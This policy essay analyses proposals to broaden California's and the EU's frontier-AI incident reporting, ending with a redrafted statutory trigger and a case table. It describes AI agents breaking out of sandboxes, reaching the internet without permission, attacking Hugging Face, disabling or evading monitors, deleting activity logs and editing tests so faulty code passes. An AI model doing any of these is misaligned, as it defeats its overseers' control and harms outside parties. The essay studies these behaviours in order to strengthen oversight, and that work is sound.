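The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 18. According to the summary published by the Governor of California, it recommends that the state "expand safety incident reporting". The summary does not list new reportable events, set a deadline or mention near misses. The report also recommends independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. An outside tester could then learn of the biological-weapons finding in Case E, but the summary does not specify whether the tester would have to tell the state.

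Almost all of these changes need legislation. A governor can direct state agencies, but only the Legislature can change SB 53's definition of an incident, extend the duty to smaller models or let Cal OES demand a company's records. The reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, expressly lets Cal OES make regulations for one purpose, accepting equivalent federal rules. The Department of Technology can only advise on the law's scope, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

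Officials could do a little without a new statute. Cal OES could probably publish guidance on how it interprets the deception category, though companies could dispute it. The state can also set up the independent verification organizations that Newsom approved in a separate law in September. The executive order gives the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish criteria for these organizations.

Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Legislature will then have to define "expand."

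### Events that a company can observe

The most detailed answer so far comes from LawAI, which wrote its proposed amendments in response to the executive order. It would require a report whenever one of these events occurs, whether or not harm follows:

- Someone gains access to unreleased model weights, changes them or copies them out without authorization.
- A model circumvents its developer's controls.
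- A model carries out a cyberattack autonomously.
- An incident damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

LawAI would also lower the threshold for reporting incidents that do cause harm. A single death or serious injury, or substantial property damage, would be enough if a model materially contributed to it through automated AI research or in one of the ways that SB 53 already treats as catastrophic.

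The main argument for such a list is that, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a company often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an episode shows greater danger, until somebody has investigated. Reporting is supposed to prompt that investigation, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on the findings.

OpenAI's experience supports them. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission, which fits the second event on LawAI's list. A 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report this to California by mid-June, nearly four weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. A report alone would not have stopped the attack, but an official might have asked whether OpenAI had fixed the problem before it resumed testing.

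Early reports can also help governments decide how to regulate, even if they don't prevent any particular attack. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter measures. Governments will gather very little evidence if most kinds of incident become reportable only after someone is injured.

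LawAI calls its categories objective, but they can still be interpreted in different ways. "Unreleased model weights" could mean the weights of a model that isn't yet on sale or, more sensibly, any weights that the developer has kept private. "Controls" is a bigger problem. A model that edits a software test so that its own faulty code passes has got around a check set by its developer. If that counts as getting around a control, a company might have to file thousands of reports from a single training run.

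Companies can use vague reporting terms to resist disclosure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, describes how carmakers responded when the US road-safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. The carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and disputed that the problems were related to safety. One later recalled its cars for the fault the regulator had identified.

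A precise exception can be just as damaging if it is badly chosen. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the intruder had also taken the encryption key. When states closed that loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. SB 53 makes a similar exception by covering stolen model weights only if the theft leads to injury, although the thief can already use the weights.

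A law could define "controls" more precisely as safeguards that limit what a model can access or record what it does. Network restrictions, passwords and activity logs would count, but the answer key to a coding exercise would not. The company would then have to find out whether one of these safeguards had failed, which its engineers need to know anyway.

Arnold and Llerena suggest a broader principle that companies should report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. They think a wide category is acceptable because the reports are short. The principle is a good guide for a legislature deciding which events to list, but it would work badly as the legal test because a company cannot easily know what would surprise a regulator.

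### Near misses and the number of reports

An event-based trigger would already cover many incidents that count as near misses under an injury-based law, including most thefts of model weights. It would leave out failed attempts, such as when a model tries to switch off its monitor but can't.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations. The first is to cover near misses, and the second is to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. LawAI also wants developers to report near misses, along with any other incident they consider material to public safety, public health or national security. It argues that this catch-all would create little legal uncertainty because it depends on the developer's own opinion. The catch-all would be hard to enforce, however,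 because the state would have to prove what the developer had believed.

The main argument for covering near misses is that they are much more common than harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82 percent caused none. A reporting rule limited to major harm would have missed more than 99 percent of those incidents. Near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to 1, according to another estimate. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but none of the known testing incidents of 2026 has led to a reported injury.

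Most mandatory systems in other industries nevertheless cover only serious harm. Near-miss systems are usually voluntary, and researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. The best-known is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, and these have revealed hazards that no other source had.

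American railroads tried to copy the aviation reporting system, also with NASA in charge. Only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought the system didn't work. Confidentiality and immunity were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part. The aviation regulator had involved the industry early in designing its system, and it runs some of its other voluntary programs with labor unions.

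AI developers look more like the railroads. Wei and Heim note that these companies compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details and employ almost no unionized staff. A purely voluntary system would probably attract only the companies that already publish their incidents. That is a reason to make near-miss reporting compulsory for AI, even though it mostly isn't in other industries.

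Even a small office could read the reports, because there are far fewer AI companies than aviation companies. California's complaint against OpenAI mentions more than 80 losses of control during testing, and each could be described in a short report. A company could also combine repeated events with the same cause, so Anthropic's 20 stray visa applications would need only one entry. Too broad a duty could still overwhelm officials, and Wei and Heim warn that a threshold can be so low that useful reports get lost among the others.

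Flexible deadlines can reduce the burden further. Arnold and Llerena would reserve urgent reports for a small number of severe incidents and let companies describe the others periodically. If a full report would distract engineers from containing an incident, the company could send a simple notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena think even events like the Hugging Face breach may allow a more relaxed timetable. That seems too lenient when an outside organization has been attacked, because stolen credentials may still work. A relaxed timetable makes more sense for an attempt that never got past the company's own defenses.

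### Should the duty follow the model or the developer?

SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models, so a company must first establish how much computing power went into the model involved in an incident. LawAI would instead tie the duty to the developer. A company that counts as a frontier developer would have to report qualifying incidents involving any of its foundation models, whether released, in internal use or still in training.

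LawAI's proposal would settle whether a partly trained model is covered. If somebody stole the weights when a developer was a third of the way through its first large training run, nobody would need to ask whether the run had already passed 10^26 operations. The proposal would also cover small models that outperform today's largest ones, as long as their developer had trained, or begun to train, a larger model.

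It would not cover a company that never planned a run above the threshold, no matter how capable its models became. California's November recommendations call for baseline safety standards for all AI developers, which may be meant to reach such companies, but those standards would not have to include incident reporting. The Legislature could lower the computing threshold or add one based on capabilities. Either change would cover more companies, including some with few staff to handle compliance.

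The drawback of LawAI's approach is that it covers trivial models as well as dangerous ones. An employee who opened the weights of a small experimental model without permission would trigger the same duty as a spy who copied the company's best system. Limiting the duty to foundation models excludes narrow software, such as a program that only recognizes handwriting, but it would still cover the many small general-purpose models that laboratories train. The simplest remedy would be to let the regulator exempt models it considers harmless.

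### Updating the list by regulation

LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to add categories of reportable incident without a new statute. LawAI cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of how quickly and unpredictably capabilities can change.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the list of reportable events should also be able to shrink. Reporting is partly meant to bring surprises to light, and an event may stop being surprising once researchers understand it and companies have fixed the cause. A regulator could then drop that event from the list, or move it to a periodic summary, to reduce paperwork.

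Companies can fairly object to facing fines under rules that an agency could rewrite. In response, the Legislature could require public notice before a change and limit Cal OES's rules to events that a company can observe. It might also let Cal OES exempt whole classes of models.

Delay is a more serious danger. Definitions under the 2022 federal cyberattack-reporting law, for example, are unsettled. California could avoid delay by putting a complete list in the statute, so that the duty applies from the first day, and using regulations only to revise the list.

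### A duty to look, and the power to investigate

Even under a wider definition, companies couldn't report incidents they never noticed. LawAI therefore proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by choosing not to look. In the Australian case, this duty would have let a regulator ask whether OpenAI had searched its old runs quickly enough.

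Sometimes the victim notices an incident first but doesn't know whom to contact, as happened at RubyGems. GovAI recommends more reliable "agent attribution", meaning ways to establish which agent carried out an action. If the agent's traffic had identified its developer, RubyGems could have contacted OpenAI the same day. But an agent that had already broken out of its sandbox might hide or forge that information, so attribution would help most with careless agents that aren't trying to hide.

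Investigators also need developers to preserve evidence. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must keep, and LawAI would require them to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

These duties are relevant to the objection that wider reporting would punish careful companies, which find more problems because they test more. In response, Arnold and Llerena mainly propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that no company can gain by skipping them. They also argue, crediting METR, that periodic reports remove some of the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch. They add that laws could let companies aggregate and anonymize what they report.

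Minimum requirements are the strongest of these replies because they address companies that don't look for problems, but they depend on someone checking the quality of the tests. California's proposal for independent testing at every stage would help, and so would an exclusion for behavior that a closed test was built to provoke. A company that goes well beyond the minimum would probably still be at some disadvantage, because it will find things that others miss. The regulator will have to avoid treating a long list of reports as a sign of bad practice.

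A report is usually too short to explain what went wrong. LawAI would let Cal OES compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish its findings. GovAI would require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. Developers would then have to plan a fix, and someone would check that they had carried it out. The brief notes that the EU does not require an external investigation either, although the AI Office can start its own.

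The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, is a possible model. It has no regulatory authority, is insulated from politics, and lets outside experts and the parties involved take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because participants get access to information about the incident. Cal OES is similar in that it cannot fine anyone. An investigation of this kind would also have avoided the restrictions that OpenAI placed on the outside team that examined the Hugging Face breach.

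Powers like these depend on the staff who use them. Khan similarly argues that a proposed federal evaluation of models before release would bind companies only as far as the evaluating agency could keep up with them. Khan also argues that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might work faster and more independently than a new private assessment industry. California has so far chosen private verification organizations. They could test models routinely, but public officials are better suited to investigate serious incidents because they don't depend on the developers for contracts.

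### What the EU could change without a new law

In Europe, the AI Office could widen its interpretation of a serious incident by amending its guidelines. Bastians and Herbosch want the guidelines to confirm that attacks carried out by a model count as serious cybersecurity breaches. They also want the guidelines to cover near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk.

Besides cyberattacks, their proposal would cover any event in which one of the Code of Practice's other systemic risks materializes or materially increases. Those risks include loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The finding in Case E might then be reportable, because a test showing that a model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon is good evidence that the risk is higher than the company had thought.

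But "material increase" requires the kind of judgment that LawAI, which published both sets of proposals, wants to remove from California's law. The phrase may cause less trouble in Europe, where signatories of the Code must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, so they have an earlier estimate to compare against. A company could still dispute whether the increase was material, so a list of events, as in the California proposal, would be easier to enforce.

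Unreleased models are harder to cover through guidelines. Bastians and Herbosch suggest extending the duty to a model that a company uses only in-house if the incident has a foreseeable, substantial impact in the EU, for example because the model acted there. That would cover Case D if the hospital was in Lyon. It would be less useful for a theft from a server in California when nobody could yet foresee the theft's effects in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch acknowledge that the act may not support such a broad reading, so a legally secure extension would require amending the act.

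The more the Commission uses guidelines to add to the four harms listed in the act, the more likely a company is to challenge a fine and win.

### Lawsuits and trade secrets

The fear that a report will become evidence in a lawsuit affects what people report. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit gets documents from the other. They also warn that firms expecting litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. A broader duty could then leave investigators with less to examine.

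GovAI recommends trying out safe harbors, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Bastians and Herbosch mention aviation's protection from sanctions as a far-reaching example. They also suggest a milder version, in which the AI Office would announce that it considers companies to be acting in good faith if they report all their incidents, and would monitor them instead of punishing them.

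Complete immunity would be a bad trade for the public, because a developer that could escape every claim by filing a short form might spend less on containing its models, and Hugging Face could be left to pay for its own repairs. A narrower rule would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from the company's logs. The five-year preservation rule would ensure that those logs still existed. A company that reported late or left out important facts would lose the protection.

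Even that may not make companies candid about near misses. Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems can aim at learning or accountability, but few achieve both because the threat of a penalty discourages the openness that learning requires. Penalties can still be useful. One study they cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because the laws deterred unsafe practices.

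California could separate the two aims. The attorney general would still have access to reports of actual incidents, while a log of near misses would stay with Cal OES and could not be the basis for a penalty. The Legislature would have to prohibit Cal OES from passing the log to prosecutors, because companies would otherwise have little reason to trust the arrangement.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to a first report than to an investigation. A company can report that an intruder copied its weights, or that a model disabled a monitor, without revealing how it trained the model. An investigation needs more sensitive details, such as the design of the sandbox or the rewards used in training. LawAI's proposal would let Cal OES share reports with federal agencies and other states under equivalent confidentiality rules, and send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability.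 In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass favor sharing more widely, with industry and civil society as well as government.

There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from an alert won't do much to hide its identity, so the alert should describe only the flaw and the fix.

### A redrafted trigger for California

A trigger that combined the best of these proposals could replace SB 53's weights and deception categories, while the categories for catastrophic harm and for injuries from loss of control remained. It might read:

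> A frontier developer must report any of these events within 15 days if it involves a foundation model that the developer trains, tests or uses: (1) a person or model accesses, copies or alters the foundation model's weights without authorization; (2) the foundation model disables, evades or falsifies a safeguard that limits its access or records its actions; or (3) the foundation model enters or disrupts another party's computer system without permission. This duty applies even if no one is harmed, but it does not cover conduct that stays inside a closed test designed to provoke it. The developer must record failed attempts in a quarterly log.

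| Case | Current law | Redrafted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A: weights of an unfinished model copied, nobody hurt | Not reportable | Reportable |
| B: model in training tampers with its monitoring | Uncertain | Reportable if the tampering worked, otherwise logged |
| C: model in internal use hides its actions from staff | Uncertain, but a stronger case than B | Reportable if it evaded or falsified monitoring |
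| D: model under test disrupts a hospital, patient injured | Probably reportable | Reportable |
| E: test finds major help with biological weapons | Not reportable | Not reportable as an incident |

In Case A, the developer would only have to establish that somebody had copied the weights without permission. It wouldn't matter how far training had progressed or what the thief did next.

The duty to report Case B would no longer depend on whether the model meant to deceive anyone. If it switched off a monitor to free up memory, the company would still have to report that the monitor had failed. Some of these reports will be dull, but they will be short, and they are worth requiring because an engineer's first guess about why a model did something may be wrong.

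Case C would still require some judgment. It would clearly cover a model that deleted entries from its activity log, but it would not cover one that finished a task without mentioning a skipped step, because that model did not evade a safeguard. This limit excludes some dishonest behavior, but without it a company might have to report every incomplete answer a model gave its staff.

The third clause removes the main doubt in Case D, whether the developer had lost control. It would apply even if the testers had aimed the model at the real hospital by mistake. The exclusion for closed tests would not apply, because the model's actions reached outside the test. The third clause would also have covered the Hugging Face breach, but not the visa applications or the false police tip, because the models used public forms for those.

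The trigger deliberately leaves out Case E. California's July 2025 version relied on the developer's own danger threshold, which gave companies a reason to set that threshold high or test less. LawAI's proposal handles Case E better by requiring large developers to send Cal OES a quarterly risk report, covering each category of catastrophic risk and any conclusion that a model has reached, or will probably reach, a dangerous capability. If a risk turned out to be substantially higher than last reported, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the state. The finding in Case E would then reach Cal OES faster than the theft in Case A, which seems right if the model could help someone make a biological weapon and employees already have access to it.
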